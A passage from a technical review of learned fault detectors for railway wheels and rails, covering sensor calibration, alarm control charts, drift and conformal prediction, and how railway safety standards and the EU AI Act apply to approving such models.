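Speed variation lowered the area most for the CNN autoencoder, by 0.039, and did not affect the Anomaly Transformer. The bursts lowered it by 0.117 to 0.161 for every model. In the constructed signals, a burst lasts 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, the same range as a level shift, and can be just as high on the axle channels, which helps explain the larger drop. On a real train, a rough patch of rail or a loose component could produce a similar burst, so such noise is a plausible reason the field data were so difficult.

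The small effect of speed is weaker evidence because the random factors are the same in the training and test signals, so no model faced a speed range it had not trained on. The test also represents speed changes by altering a simple wave, while on a real train speed moves the excitation towards or away from the resonances of the rail. Stage 2 therefore does not show that a detector trained at 80 km/h would work at 130 km/h.

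The proposed model trained on examples of the anomalies as well as normal signals, and learned to reconstruct both. It detects the anomalies mainly from unusual patterns in its attention weights. Its scores therefore measure how well it recognises the kinds of anomaly it was trained on, and a new kind of defect might be harder to detect.

Ma and colleagues stress computing speed, because a train should report a broken rail before the next train arrives. With six channels, their model processed 3,000 synthetic signals in 502.5 seconds, compared with 673.5 seconds for the Anomaly Transformer. The signals represent 6,000 seconds of travel, so both models kept up easily. But the synthetic signals have 100 samples a second, while the real data have 2,000. If computing time grew in proportion, neither model would keep up on the same hardware.

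### Cameras, ultrasound and reviewers

Cameras avoid the effects of speed on vibration, but Li and colleagues report that camera images are affected by lighting, shutter speed, resolution and the cleanliness of the track. Water can also block the window of laser systems that measure rail shape. A camera cannot measure the depth of a defect or the force it causes. Studies reviewed by Bouketta and colleagues report accuracies of about 80% to 99% for classifying rail defects in images, but they use different data sets and do not show how a model trained on one data set would perform on another line or in winter.

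Ultrasound can find cracks that cameras and accelerometers would miss. Conventional probes need a film of water to carry the sound into the steel, so frost or grease on the rail can weaken the echo. Swiss staff confirm the ultrasonic vehicle's findings on site with a handheld instrument. Experts in the office check the images of defects found by camera before the defects enter the database.

A railway can use only as many alarms as these reviewers can check. In the Swiss trial, they could check about 100 welds per region each quarter, or 400 across the four regions, and Hoelzl set the outlier thresholds with this capacity in mind. A 2% false alarm rate over about 24,000 healthy welds would produce about 480 false alarms per run, more than the reviewers could check in three months. Many would recur on the next run, so the railway would need to record which welds reviewers had cleared and check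 them again if the vibration grew.

Expert reviewers also make mistakes. They reached different conclusions about the same weld and often recorded only advanced damage. Hoelzl suggests using a model that estimates its own uncertainty, so that experts could recheck the least certain cases and correct the labels before the next round of training. The Swiss trial did not test this.

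## How can a railway tell a new fault from changed traffic or a failing sensor?

Damage, new traffic and a failing sensor can all raise the same reading, so staff who recheck a doubtful alarm have to decide whether to examine the wheel, the train or the detector. Railways can start with the detector, which they can test with a vehicle of known weight.

### Locomotives as test weights

Trafikverket is developing an automatic check of its detectors that uses locomotives, because a locomotive's mean load stays almost constant while the weight of a wagon or coach depends on what it carries. For each detector, the check compares a month of measured locomotive loads with the weights in the national vehicle register. It flags a detector whose measurements are far off on average or scatter more than the manufacturer specifies. Nielsen and colleagues report that finding faulty detectors by hand takes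 a lot of time, covers one device at a time and often depends on a specialist's judgement.

Trafikverket's tolerance for locomotive mean loads is ±5%. The locomotives that pull the steel wagons weigh 125 tonnes and have six axles, so the measured load on each axle should be between about 19.8 and 21.9 tonnes. The detector at Degerbäcken measured much closer to the true weight than the one at Skorped. At both sites, the measured load was lower on the middle axle of each bogie than on the outer two. Because two separate detectors show the same pattern, it probably comes from the locomotive, and a check that assumed six equal axle loads could wrongly flag the sensors as faulty. Ice in the bogies also adds some weight in winter.

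A Norwegian weighing station on the line between Oslo and Trondheim calibrates itself using ordinary trains. In *Train Classification Using a Weigh-in-Motion System and Associated Algorithms*, Zakharenko, Frøseth and Rönnquist (2022) identified each locomotive type by the distances between its axles, then adjusted six strain-gauge channels until the measured loads fitted the known ones. For the most common locomotives, the average axle load came within 0.3 tonnes of the reference, with a scatter of up to 4.5%. Single channels were less accurate, with averages from 9.4 to 12.1 tonnes for wheel loads that should have been 10.5 tonnes. Taking the median of the three channels on each rail, then averaging the two axles of a bogie, removed most of this error.

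The Norwegian result is probably a favourable case, because trains pass the station at no more than 50 km/h, which keeps the dynamic forces small. The reference loads are also rounded to whole tonnes, which can introduce an error of 2.4% for a 21-tonne axle.

North American rules require calibration at least every three years, though manufacturers usually recommend it every six or twelve months. Stewart, Flynn and Marquis (2019), in *An Implementation Guide for Wayside Detector Systems*, advise using vehicles of very different weights, such as a locomotive and an empty car, to check that readings rise in proportion to load. Between calibrations, the mean loads of familiar cars can reveal a drifting strain gauge. On the Metro-North commuter railroad near New York, 17.5% of one car's mean-load readings and 17.7% of another's were above the weight of a full car. The similarity suggests a common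 cause, either the detector or overcrowded trains. Stewart and colleagues subtract the detector's 10% error margin from these percentages, but that margin applies to the load, not to the number of readings, so their estimate of the remaining error is unreliable.

All these comparisons depend on matching each measurement to the right vehicle. A whole train can lack tag readings if the axle count of one of its vehicles is uncertain. For vehicles missing from the national register, the detector estimates the axle count from the distances between axles. If a tag from a neighbouring track gets into the data, the damage on one wheel seems to disappear while a sound wheel on another vehicle seems to develop a flat overnight. Some rented locomotives have tags at the wrong corner, which could also distort the locomotive check. The Norwegian method compares the measured axle spacing with the register,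 which would catch a mismatch between vehicles of different types but not between two identical wagons.

### A correct weight does not prove a correct impact

Measurements of a wheel's static load are easy to calibrate because the load is known in advance and stays the same across all the sensors. Trafikverket's supplier calibrates a strain-gauge detector by running a test train with different axle loads at speeds from 20 to 200 km/h, in steps of 10 km/h. Impact measurements are harder to calibrate because the true force is unknown and varies from run to run, even for the same wheel.

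Dropping a weight on the rail is only a partial substitute for a real impact. After the 2006 acceptance tests, the testers recommended a digital filter to correct each sensor's response at different frequencies. The detector's construction also affects how the rail responds. When researchers struck the rail at Sunderbyn with an instrumented hammer, it responded quite differently inside the detector than on the plain track beside it.

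A detector can weigh trains correctly and still measure impacts badly. Nielsen and colleagues judged the mean loads at Mellansjö accurate, but the dynamic loads there were implausibly high. Monthly checks based on locomotive weight could repeatedly miss this error.

A wheel with known damage would be a better reference for impacts. Maglio and colleagues laser-scanned the wheel they ran over the detector at Sunderbyn, and a railway could run such a wheel over all its detectors. It would need several runs at each site to average out variation in where the damage hits the rail, and it would need to rescan the wheel occasionally because the damage wears. The results would show which detectors give different readings, but not which reading is correct.

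### What alarm counts reveal

Nielsen and colleagues recommend plotting alarms per 1,000 axles at each detector. In their plots, the two detectors with known faults, Mellansjö and Hållsta, stand out from Degerbäcken and Skorped.

Mellansjö had more alarms in the summer of 2022 than in the previous winter, although winter is normally worse for wheels. Trafikverket confirmed a software problem there, which lasted until March 2023. In the following year, there were more alarms in winter than in summer. But the rule that ignores alarms with peak loads below 150 kN took effect in April 2023, a month after the software repair, so the counts alone can't separate the effects of the two changes. Applying the new rule to the old records would separate them, if the railway still has the peak loads.

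The detector at Hållsta had a hardware problem in early 2024 and returned to regular operation on 26 March. The dynamic loads of steel wagons there were higher that winter than in the months before and after. Loaded wagons with cast-iron brake blocks also had a much higher average dynamic load on the left side than on the right, but wagons with composite blocks did not. This left-right difference is hard to interpret because the detectors report sides of the wagon, not of the track, and wagons can face either way in a train. A bad sensor under one rail could therefore affect the records for both sides.

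Mellansjö and Hållsta use fibre-optic sensors, while Degerbäcken and Skorped use strain gauges, so some of the gap may come from the type of detector rather than from a fault. This will matter more in future because Trafikverket plans to replace all its strain-gauge detectors with fibre-optic ones over twelve years and to move some to better sites. Each replacement changes the data a learned detector receives, even if the trains stay the same. Running the old and new equipment side by side for a few months would measure the difference.

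### A control chart for alarms

A control chart helps to decide whether a rise in alarms is larger than chance would produce. Across the four Swedish detectors, 0.114% of the axles with cast-iron brake blocks triggered a ratio alarm, so a detector that measures 20,000 such axles a month should record about 23. If the alarms are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly count is the square root of its average, here about 4.8. The chart sets its upper limit three standard deviations above the average:

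limit = 22.8 + 3 × √22.8 ≈ 37

Staff investigate any month with more than 37 alarms. By chance alone, the count would exceed this limit about once in 450 months at one detector, or once in 15 months across a network of 30 detectors. A count of eight or fewer is also worth checking, because a dead sensor produces no alarms.

The chart takes longer to detect small changes than large ones. If a fault doubled the average to 46, the count would exceed the limit in almost nine months out of ten. If the average rose by half, to 34, the count would exceed the limit in only about one month in four.

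Alarms are not independent, because one damaged wheelset can cross the same detector many times. If each damaged wheelset caused four alarms in a month, the standard deviation would double and the limit would have to rise to about 51. Counting wheelsets instead of alarms avoids this problem. The baseline of 0.114% includes alarms from the faulty periods at Mellansjö and Hållsta, so it is probably too high for a healthy detector. A baseline from months when staff had checked the equipment would be safer.

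Traffic can also push the count over the limit. Almost all ratio alarms come from empty wagons. If they make up half the baseline traffic, a month with 20,000 empty axles and no loaded ones would produce about 46 alarms from normal traffic. The season also affects the count. In North American freight data from 2004 to 2012, high-impact readings were 80 to 300% more frequent in winter, which would lift a summer average of 23 to between 41 and 91. Metro-North flagged about eight times as many wheels in November as in an average month the rest of the year, because fallen leaves make the rails slippery.

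A railway can keep a separate chart for each season and load group. It can also compare detectors that the same trains cross. Suppose three such detectors normally produce equal numbers of alarms, but one month they record 23, 23 and 46. The last detector has half of the 92 alarms, which is 3.4 standard deviations above its expected share of one third. If a hard winter doubled all three counts, the shares would stay equal.

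### One wheel at several sensors, several wheels at one

The same kind of comparison works within a single detector. Cortis, Giulianelli and colleagues studied a system at a freight terminal in Verona, Italy, with 14 measuring sections on each rail (*Self-Diagnosis Method for Checking the Wayside Systems for Wheel-Rail Vertical Load Measurement*, 2017). A wheel should give a similar signal at every section, so if a section's load lies far outside the range of the others, the method leaves it out of the average and treats it as a sign of a sensor malfunction or a problem with the track. If there are too many outliers, staff analyse the data by hand.

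In the published example, section 12 was an outlier for the third axle of one vehicle. Its readings for the vehicle's other wheels were all above average too, but not by enough for the test to flag them. Across all eight wheels, the section read about 6 kN (8%) too high. Damage to one wheel cannot explain this, and a single bad gauge is unlikely because section 12 read high on both rails. Uneven track at that point is a more likely cause.

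A wheel flat would instead produce a high reading at one or two sections for one wheel and normal readings there for its neighbours. Discarding outliers makes sense when weighing a train, but it would also discard the high readings caused by a flat. Taking the median, as the Norwegian station does, has the same effect. An impact detector should therefore discard a section's readings only if they are also wrong for other wheels.

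A railway can also compare readings from detectors along a route. A flat that formed between two detectors should raise the readings at every later one, though with much scatter. Some detectors tend to read higher than others, so a railway should compare readings with each site's usual level for sound wheels, which depends on the load. The detectors at Degerbäcken and Skorped agree well for loaded steel wagons, but dynamic loads are higher for loaded wagons at Degerbäcken and for empty wagons at Skorped.

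The effect of speed can be mistaken for a difference between detectors. In May 2010, detectors at two American sites measured the same freight-car wheel within about a day, first at 42.6 mph (69 km/h) and then at 48.7 mph (78 km/h). The load was higher at the faster site. Stewart and colleagues attribute the rise to speed, but each site had its own detector, so these two readings alone are not enough to tell whether the speed or the change of detector caused it.

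| Comparison | New wheel fault | Changed traffic | Sensor or track problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel at successive detectors | High from one date onwards | Varies with speed or load | High or low at one site |
| Many wheels at one detector | One wheel stands out | One type of train or load group shifts | All types shift |
| Alarm counts along a route | Small rise after the damage | Similar rise at all sites | Rise or fall at one site |
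| Locomotive mean loads | Normal | Normal | Often wrong, but normal if only impacts are misread |

The causes can overlap, and a badly loaded wagon can produce a high peak load without any damage. In one North American study, about 12% of high loads came from uneven loading of the left and right wheels. Subtracting the mean load from the peak reveals most of these cases.

A workshop inspection is still the most direct evidence of a fault. On one Metro-North car between 2010 and 2015, the detector raised an alarm before three of the six wheel repairs it could have prompted. Two other alarms had no recorded repair. Without a note of what staff found, nobody can tell whether these were false alarms or ignored faults.

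### Checks for learned detectors

A learned detector uses many more inputs than a single peak load, so staff cannot check them all by eye. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to check whether an input has changed. It compares the share of readings below each value in two periods and finds the largest gap. With 20,000 axles in each period, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level, so almost any timetable change would trigger the test. The railway should instead set its own limit from the gaps between months that it knows were normal.

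It helps to test speed, mean load and axle spacing for shifts separately from the features that describe impacts. A shift in speed, mean load or axle spacing indicates different traffic. A shift only in the impact features may come from the sensors or the trains. For example, a change of brake blocks would shift the dynamic loads but not the axle loads, and could look like sensor drift unless the railway also checks the vehicle register. A few new wheel flats among 20,000 axles would hardly shift either group of features.

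*TARD* (2025) builds this division into the detector, adapting to system parameters and to sensor measurements with different methods. The detector substantially improved fault detection at two industrial facilities that handle mixed flows, but those tests did not involve trains.

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a single passage is unlike the training data. Checking speed and load separately against their ranges is not enough. In Mattsson's data, the wagons ran at speeds up to 120 km/h and had axle loads up to 25 tonnes, but no loaded wagon exceeded 90 km/h. A 22-tonne axle at 110 km/h would be within both ranges, but the model would not have been trained on that combination.

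An unfamiliar signal can also be the fault the railway wants to find. *Generalized Out-of-distribution Fault Diagnosis (GOOFD) via Internal Contrastive Learning* (2023) treats unknown faults as the outliers, but on a railway a new type of wagon could also be an outlier. Scoring the operating conditions and the impact signal separately would reduce the confusion. If the conditions are unfamiliar, the fault score is not reliable. If the conditions are familiar but the impact signal is not, the wheel or the sensor needs checking.

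*Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a model's response to operating conditions to choose reliable samples before updating the model. The method diagnosed faults more accurately than competing methods on gearbox and motor data. A wheel detector that updates itself, like that of Lourenço and colleagues, would need a similar filter to avoid learning from a failing sensor.

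Some readings are abnormal only in their context, such as a hot brake on level track that would be normal on a descent. Bouketta and colleagues call these contextual anomalies. Railways already use thresholds that depend on conditions. According to Stewart and colleagues, the Canadian Pacific railway takes a car out of service if the measured impact exceeds 140 kips (623 kN), or if the impact adjusted to a speed of 50 mph exceeds 170 kips (756 kN). In northern Ontario the limits are 130 kips measured and 150 kips adjusted, probably because rails break more easily in the cold. The speed adjustment may be wrong for wheel flats whose impact force peaks at a low speed and then falls.

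A learned detector could have a threshold for each combination of load, speed and wagon type. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only one healthy passage in 1,000 lies above the threshold, so setting it well takes several thousand healthy passages for each combination. Steel wagons provide these within weeks, but a rare wagon type may take years. Setting a separate threshold for each detector is riskier, because a threshold based on Mellansjö's readings during its software problem would have classed the faulty readings as normal.

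### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to attach a stated confidence to a model's answers. For a wheel detector, it would work as follows:

1. The railway sets aside n inspected wheels that the model did not train on.
2. Each wheel gets a score for how badly the model's output fits its true label, for example one minus the probability that the model gave to that label.
3. For an allowed error rate α, the cut-off q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest. With 99 wheels and α = 10%, this is the 90th score.
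4. For a new wheel, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than q. The answer may be "healthy", "flat", both or neither.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the guarantee, where Y is the true answer and C(X) the set that the method returns for signal X:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, and only if new cases resemble the calibration set. It does not apply to each wheel type separately. Because faults are rare, a detector that labelled every wheel healthy would meet a 99% guarantee, so the railway would have to calibrate healthy and faulty wheels separately. A 99% guarantee for faulty wheels requires at least 99 of them for calibration. Mattsson's 149 damaged wheelsets would be enough for one group, but not for separate groups by speed and load.

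Researchers have tested conformal prediction on other railway equipment. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), a camera system drew boxes around trackside signals, and conformal prediction enlarged each box to cover the whole signal. Before the correction, the boxes fully covered 10.6% of the detected signals. Afterwards, two versions of the method covered 92.1% and 89.4%, against a target of 90%. These figures exclude signals that the camera system missed, which conformal prediction cannot recover.

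*CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applied it to track circuits, which use electric current in the rails to detect trains. At a 99% confidence level, the method returned an average of 1.06 labels per case, so it almost always gave a single label. But it assumes the data are independent and come from the same distribution.

Drift violates that assumption. Suppose the scores of healthy wheels follow a bell curve and the cut-off gives a 1% false alarm rate. If rougher brake blocks raise every score by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to about 9%. If smoother blocks lower the scores by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.04%, but wheel flats under those wagons also score lower and are easier to miss. Recalibration would restore the guarantee once the railway had inspected enough wheels from the new traffic.

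### When the model should not decide

A model can abstain when the operating conditions are unfamiliar, or when conformal prediction returns both labels or none. The railway then needs another way to judge the wheel, such as the 350 kN limit or an inspection. About 6% of the track-circuit method's answers had two labels, assuming none were empty or had more than two. At that rate, a wheel detector would leave 1,200 of 20,000 axles undecided each month, far more than the 23 that would trigger a ratio alarm. Inspecting them all would be impractical, but the railway could use the fixed limits to judge most of them, and the workshop could check wheels that remain undecided at several detectors in a row.

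The fixed limits do not help if the sensor is failing, because they use the same readings. The railway then has to rely on the next working detector or on an inspection at a yard, and it needs to know how far a train will run before it reaches either.

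## What assurance do railways and regulators ask for?

The distance to the next working detector depends partly on policy. Trafikverket wants a detector for hot axle boxes and hot wheels at least every 70 km on single track, every 50 km on double track and about every 40 km on the Iron Ore Line. Nielsen and colleagues report that it also plans to build more wheel impact load detectors, but to space them further apart. The difference in spacing is based on the D-RAIL research project, which found broken axles, wheels and bearing boxes among the main causes of freight derailments. Trafikverket expects out-of-round wheels to cause fewer derailments.

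Before relying on a detector, railways currently ask mostly for evidence about the sensor, and they use a fixed limit and an inspector to judge its readings. With a learned detector, part of that judgement depends on a model, and most methods for approving such models are still proposals.

### How Sweden checks the detectors it has

Trafikverket requires a wheel impact load detector to stand on flat, straight track where trains run faster than 30 km/h and do not brake or accelerate for a signal. The track may have no switch, crossing, bridge, rail joint or faulty sleeper within 150 m, and no thermite weld (a joint cast in molten steel) or rail surface defect within 50 m. The gauge may be at most 3 mm wider or 2 mm narrower than the nominal 1,435 mm, and one rail may lie at most 2 mm above the other. Places where snow collects are unsuitable, and the manufacturer has to approve the final choice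 of site.

These rules remove several of the conditions that change a wheel's signal, so they would help a learned model as much as they help a force limit. They do not affect wagon weight or brake block type.

The railway tests each type of detector before buying it. In 2006 Banverket, Trafikverket's predecessor, used a special vehicle to shake the track at up to 200 Hz and a sledgehammer to produce impulses up to 1,000 Hz. Banverket approved the strain-gauge detector for weighing and for finding wheel flats, despite its inaccuracy around 350 Hz. It approved a competing detector called BAAS, which measured how far the rail bends, for finding wheel flats but not for weighing.

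Using the sensor with a model that reads the whole signal would be a new task. Checking the force limit requires only the signal's peak, while a model may learn to rely on vibration near 350 Hz, where rough treads also excite the track. The 2006 approval doesn't show that the sensor is accurate enough for this use.

Technicians service every detector once a year, the strain-gauge type between June and August. On that type, they measure voltages, look for cracks and damp, test the gauges' insulation and resistance, and move back any sleeper that has shifted by more than 30 mm. Before they finish, they check that the system has stored the next train's measurements correctly. They must report every fault and confirm that those from the previous visit have been repaired. The supplier must also examine the data every other week and file a list of its analyses and actions. If that rule already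 applied in 2022, the software problem at Mellansjö persisted through many such checks.

The last safeguard is the person who inspects the wheel after an alarm. This inspection can catch false alarms but not missed damage, because it only covers wheels that the detector flagged.

### Advice or safety function

A safety function, which a railway relies on to keep a risk acceptable, needs much more evidence than equipment that only helps staff plan their work. Railways use the learned detectors described earlier for advice. The Swiss Federal Railways algorithms help the railway report a faulty vehicle to its operator, and in the Swiss weld trial experts reviewed photographs of the suspect welds. The checks that existed before these systems still apply to any fault they miss.

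The same model can move from one class to the other without any change to its code:

| Use of the learned score | Effect of a missed fault | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Book the wheel into a workshop | The force limit still applies | A needless inspection |
| Stop the train | The force limit still applies | A needless stop |
| Cancel an alarm from the force limit | A damaged wheel stays in service | The original alarm stands |

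Only the last use makes the railway depend on the model to catch a fault that another system has already flagged. It is also commercially attractive, because a stop like the one at Via costs tens of thousands of kronor and a model could learn which ratio alarms rarely lead to a repair. Trafikverket already cancels some alarms with its 150 kN minimum peak load, but that rule is the same for every wheel and anyone can check it.

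A railway can also come to rely on a model without deciding to. If a model gives good advice for several years and the workshop then does its own wheel inspections less often, the model has become a safeguard, perhaps without anyone having asked for the evidence that a safeguard needs.

### The railway safety standards

European railways use several standards for safety-related systems. EN 50126 sets out a twelve-stage life cycle, from concept to decommissioning, in which engineers identify hazards early and derive safety requirements from them. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and describes the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2023, EN 50716 replaced EN 50128, which covered control and protection software, and EN 50657, which covered software on trains. An assessor independent of the developers reviews the evidence. The committees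 wrote these standards with signalling and train software in mind, so they do not fit a wheel detector exactly, but they show what railways expect of a safety function.

The required rigour depends on the safety integrity level, or SIL. SIL 1 allows a function at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows at most one in 100 million hours. Software does not wear out at random, so the level determines which development methods, reviews and tests engineers must use for it. A basic level, which EN 50128 called SIL 0, covers software with little or no effect on safety.

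As a rough calculation, suppose 20 freight trains of 240 wheels pass each day, one wheel in 10,000 is faulty, and a learned detector misses 5% of the faulty ones. It then misses a fault about once in 1,000 hours, a hundred times too often for SIL 1. To meet SIL 1, it could miss only one faulty wheel in 2,000. This assumes that every miss is dangerous, but most damaged wheels never break a rail. If only one miss in 1,000 were dangerous, the same detector would be within SIL 1. The result depends almost entirely on the fraction of misses that are dangerous, and rail breaks from damaged wheels are too rare to estimate that fraction from a few years of records.

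EU railways also follow the common safety method for assessing risk in Regulation 402/2013. A railway that plans a change first decides whether the change is significant. It considers how serious the consequences of a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether staff can monitor and reverse it. It also has to consider recent changes that it judged insignificant on their own. This last criterion matters most for a model that updates itself, because many small updates may each be insignificant but together produce a different detector.

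If the change is significant, the railway has to show that the risk is acceptable, and an independent body assesses the work. The method offers three ways to show this:

- **Follow an accepted code of practice.** Siting and calibration rules could serve for the sensor.
- **Compare the system with a similar one already in use.** A learned score that works beside the present force limit could use the limit as its reference.
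- **Estimate the risk explicitly.** This needs a missed-fault rate for each kind of traffic, which few studies of learned detectors report.

The standards contain little about machine learning. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, found that EN 50128 mentioned artificial intelligence only briefly, as a possible way to forecast and correct faults and choose maintenance actions, and only at SIL 0. Swiss railways use learned detectors in a similar way today. The study predates EN 50716.

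EN 50128 had rules for the data that configure a program, such as a map of the equipment along a line. Developers had to show that these data were complete, correct and compatible with the program. As Picard and colleagues point out, these rules do not transfer well to training data. A list of every signal in an area can be complete, but no dataset can contain every possible wheel passage, so completeness depends on how the passages are sampled. Training data also largely determine what a learned detector does, whereas configuration data only adjust a program whose possible behaviour is defined in its code.

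Standards for other fields offer partial help. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's intended function, even when nothing has broken. A detector that works as designed but misses wheel flats under empty wagons poses this kind of hazard. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI in general, but it gives guidance, not requirements.

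### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include safety components of products that are covered by listed EU product laws and need assessment by an outside body. The railway interoperability directive is listed, but in Section B, which covers sectors that keep their own approval systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B products after amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

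The Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy therefore do not bind the maker of a railway component directly. Instead, a clause reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 106* obliges the Commission to take them into account when it writes future technical acts about AI safety components under the railway directive. The clause has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 106*, but it sets no deadline for those acts. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for AI in Section A products such as lifts, but that date does not determine when railways will get their own rules.

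Whether a wheel detector is a safety component depends largely on what its maker sells it for. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that lawmakers changed the definition because the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

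The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) include an example close to the railway case. They list detecting whether safety-related parts are worn and need replacement as a safety function of AI, and count missed detections, false alarms and drift as malfunctions. On this reading, a model sold to prevent rail breaks has a safety function, while one sold to plan work on the wheel lathe does not.

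The lathe planner could still qualify as a safety component because of what happens when it fails. The draft's example is AI that makes a gas boiler burn efficiently, which qualifies if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Similarly, the lathe planner would probably qualify if the workshop stopped inspecting wheels that the model had not selected.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a separate set of draft examples, points the other way. It covers road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and does not name railways. It excludes predictive maintenance if the AI is only one of several precautions and the system can run safely without it. Yet it includes AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, which it also describes as an additional measure. A learned wheel score used alongside a fixed force limit resembles both examples. The product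 guidance is more relevant to railways because it covers the route by which their components would become high-risk, but both documents are drafts.

A sensor built into a train is part of a product that the railway directive regulates. It is less clear whether a detector clamped to the rail is also part of such a product, so the maker would have to settle the question with its national authority.

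The new article on testing may help sooner than the requirements. It lets each EU country decide whether to allow trials of high-risk AI in Section B products under real conditions. The provider has to agree a test plan with the authority, and the bodies that run public infrastructure have to cooperate and remove practical obstacles to access.

Britain kept the common safety method for risk when it left the EU, so the distinction between significant and minor changes matters there too. In the United States, federal rules have long required qualified staff to inspect track by eye at set intervals. Railroads could add automated inspection, but those that wanted it to replace some visual inspections have had to ask the Federal Railroad Administration for a waiver. The 90-kip limit for wheels is only guidance.

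### Proposals for approving learned systems

The most detailed railway proposal comes from engineers at Siemens. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, start from the observation that no safety standard described how to develop or assure safety-critical machine learning. MLOps is the practice of developing, releasing and monitoring learned models in one continuous loop. Their version adds safety work to each turn of the loop. They designed it for driverless trains that detect obstacles with cameras, but most of it would suit a wheel detector:

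1. Engineers define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For wheels, this would include speeds, axle loads, wagon types and temperatures.
2. They analyse hazards and derive safety requirements, then check the data and train the model.
3. They test the model alone, then with the other software in simulation, and then on the real hardware.
4. The system runs on a real line in shadow mode, where it receives live data but controls nothing. If it does well, it runs with control.
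5. An independent assessor reviews the safety case.
6. In service, monitors look for unfamiliar conditions. If they find any, the system switches to a safe state and collects data for the next version.

The safety case is a diagram that links each claim to its evidence, so that engineers can see which parts an update affects. Zeller and colleagues leave some of the hardest steps open, including how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or the operating domain change, and how an assessor can reuse earlier results for a modified system. They had not yet built the automated pipeline or tried it in an industrial case.

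The safe state also differs between the two uses. A driverless train can stop when its camera output is judged unreliable, but a wheel detector that stopped every train in unfamiliar conditions would close the line after the first change of wagon type. So the detector's safe state would have to be the fixed force limit.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, focuses on the model. Zeller and colleagues describe six stages, from defining the scope of the safety argument through data, training and verification to deployment. The method lists what developers must show at each stage and connects the hazards of the whole system to requirements on the model. For example, a wheel detector might be required to find 95% of flats longer than 60 mm under empty wagons at 70 to 120 km/h. AMLAS does not cover how the model fits into the rest of the engineering work, which the railway process is meant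 to address.

Picard and colleagues, who include engineers from the French railway SNCF, propose a general standard for data sets, a list of requirements for the particular application, and a plan for verifying them. They illustrate the approach with a camera system that reads trackside signals. Experts in the application, the measuring equipment and machine learning write the documents together. One requirement is that the data represent the situations the system will meet in service. This is difficult for wheels, because a sample in true proportion would contain almost no faults. Engineers would have to add faulty wheels and record the real proportions separately. The data can also stop being representative after approval, when a new type of wagon enters service.

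*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a broader white paper by experts from aviation, cars and railways, again including SNCF. It names seven challenges, including how to specify what a model should do, how to estimate its probability of error, and how to verify it. It covers only supervised models that finish learning before the system enters service. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, apply the same restriction to aircraft. For such models, they expect aviation regulations to stay as they are, although the technical standards would need new methods. One reason is that aircraft software developers must be able to trace each line of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for the learned weights of a network.

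*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) presents SACRED, a method for preparing a first safety case while a system is still a concept. York researchers working with Siemens developed it for a hypothetical driverless S-Bahn in Berlin. They warn that average performance can hide rare situations in which a model consistently fails. A fault detector's average performance can likewise hide failures on empty wagons.

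These proposals differ most in what happens once traffic changes:

| Proposal | Treatment of changed conditions |
|---|---|
| Zeller and colleagues | Monitor in service, fall back to a safe state, retrain and reassess |
| AMLAS | Assure the model in stages that end with its deployment |
| Picard and colleagues | Require data that represent the conditions expected in service |
| Delseny and colleagues | Assume that learning ends before service |
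| Vidot and colleagues | Assume a frozen model and leave monitoring in service to system engineers |
| SACRED | Repeat the hazard analysis if new hazards change the description of the operating domain |

*Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025), from the same York group, reports interviews about driverless trains with eight people contacted through the British train drivers' union ASLEF. The interviewees were cautious about automation and preferred technology that assists drivers. Two who had designed routes explained that new lines follow the guidelines for earlier ones, which the industry revises after incidents. A force limit with decades of use fits this practice better than a learned model, because each new version of the model starts without a record. One union safety officer argued that closing a railway also creates risk, since some passengers then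 drive. The same argument applies to needless stops after false alarms. Eight people from one union cannot represent workshop or control-room staff, who would receive most of a wheel detector's alarms.

### Approval needs a fixed system, and adaptation changes it

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Retraining changes a model's weights, and the new version may miss faulty wheels that the old one detected. If the railway never retrains the model, the approved software stays the same while traffic becomes less like the data used to approve it.

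A frozen model is the simplest to approve because it always gives the same score for the same signal. After an accident, investigators can rerun a passage and see what the detector reported. The approval should state the speeds, loads and wagon types the model covers. Outside that range, the railway would ignore the score and use the force limit alone. As the fleet changes, the approved range covers less of the traffic, so the railway has to decide in advance how small that share may become before it replaces the model.

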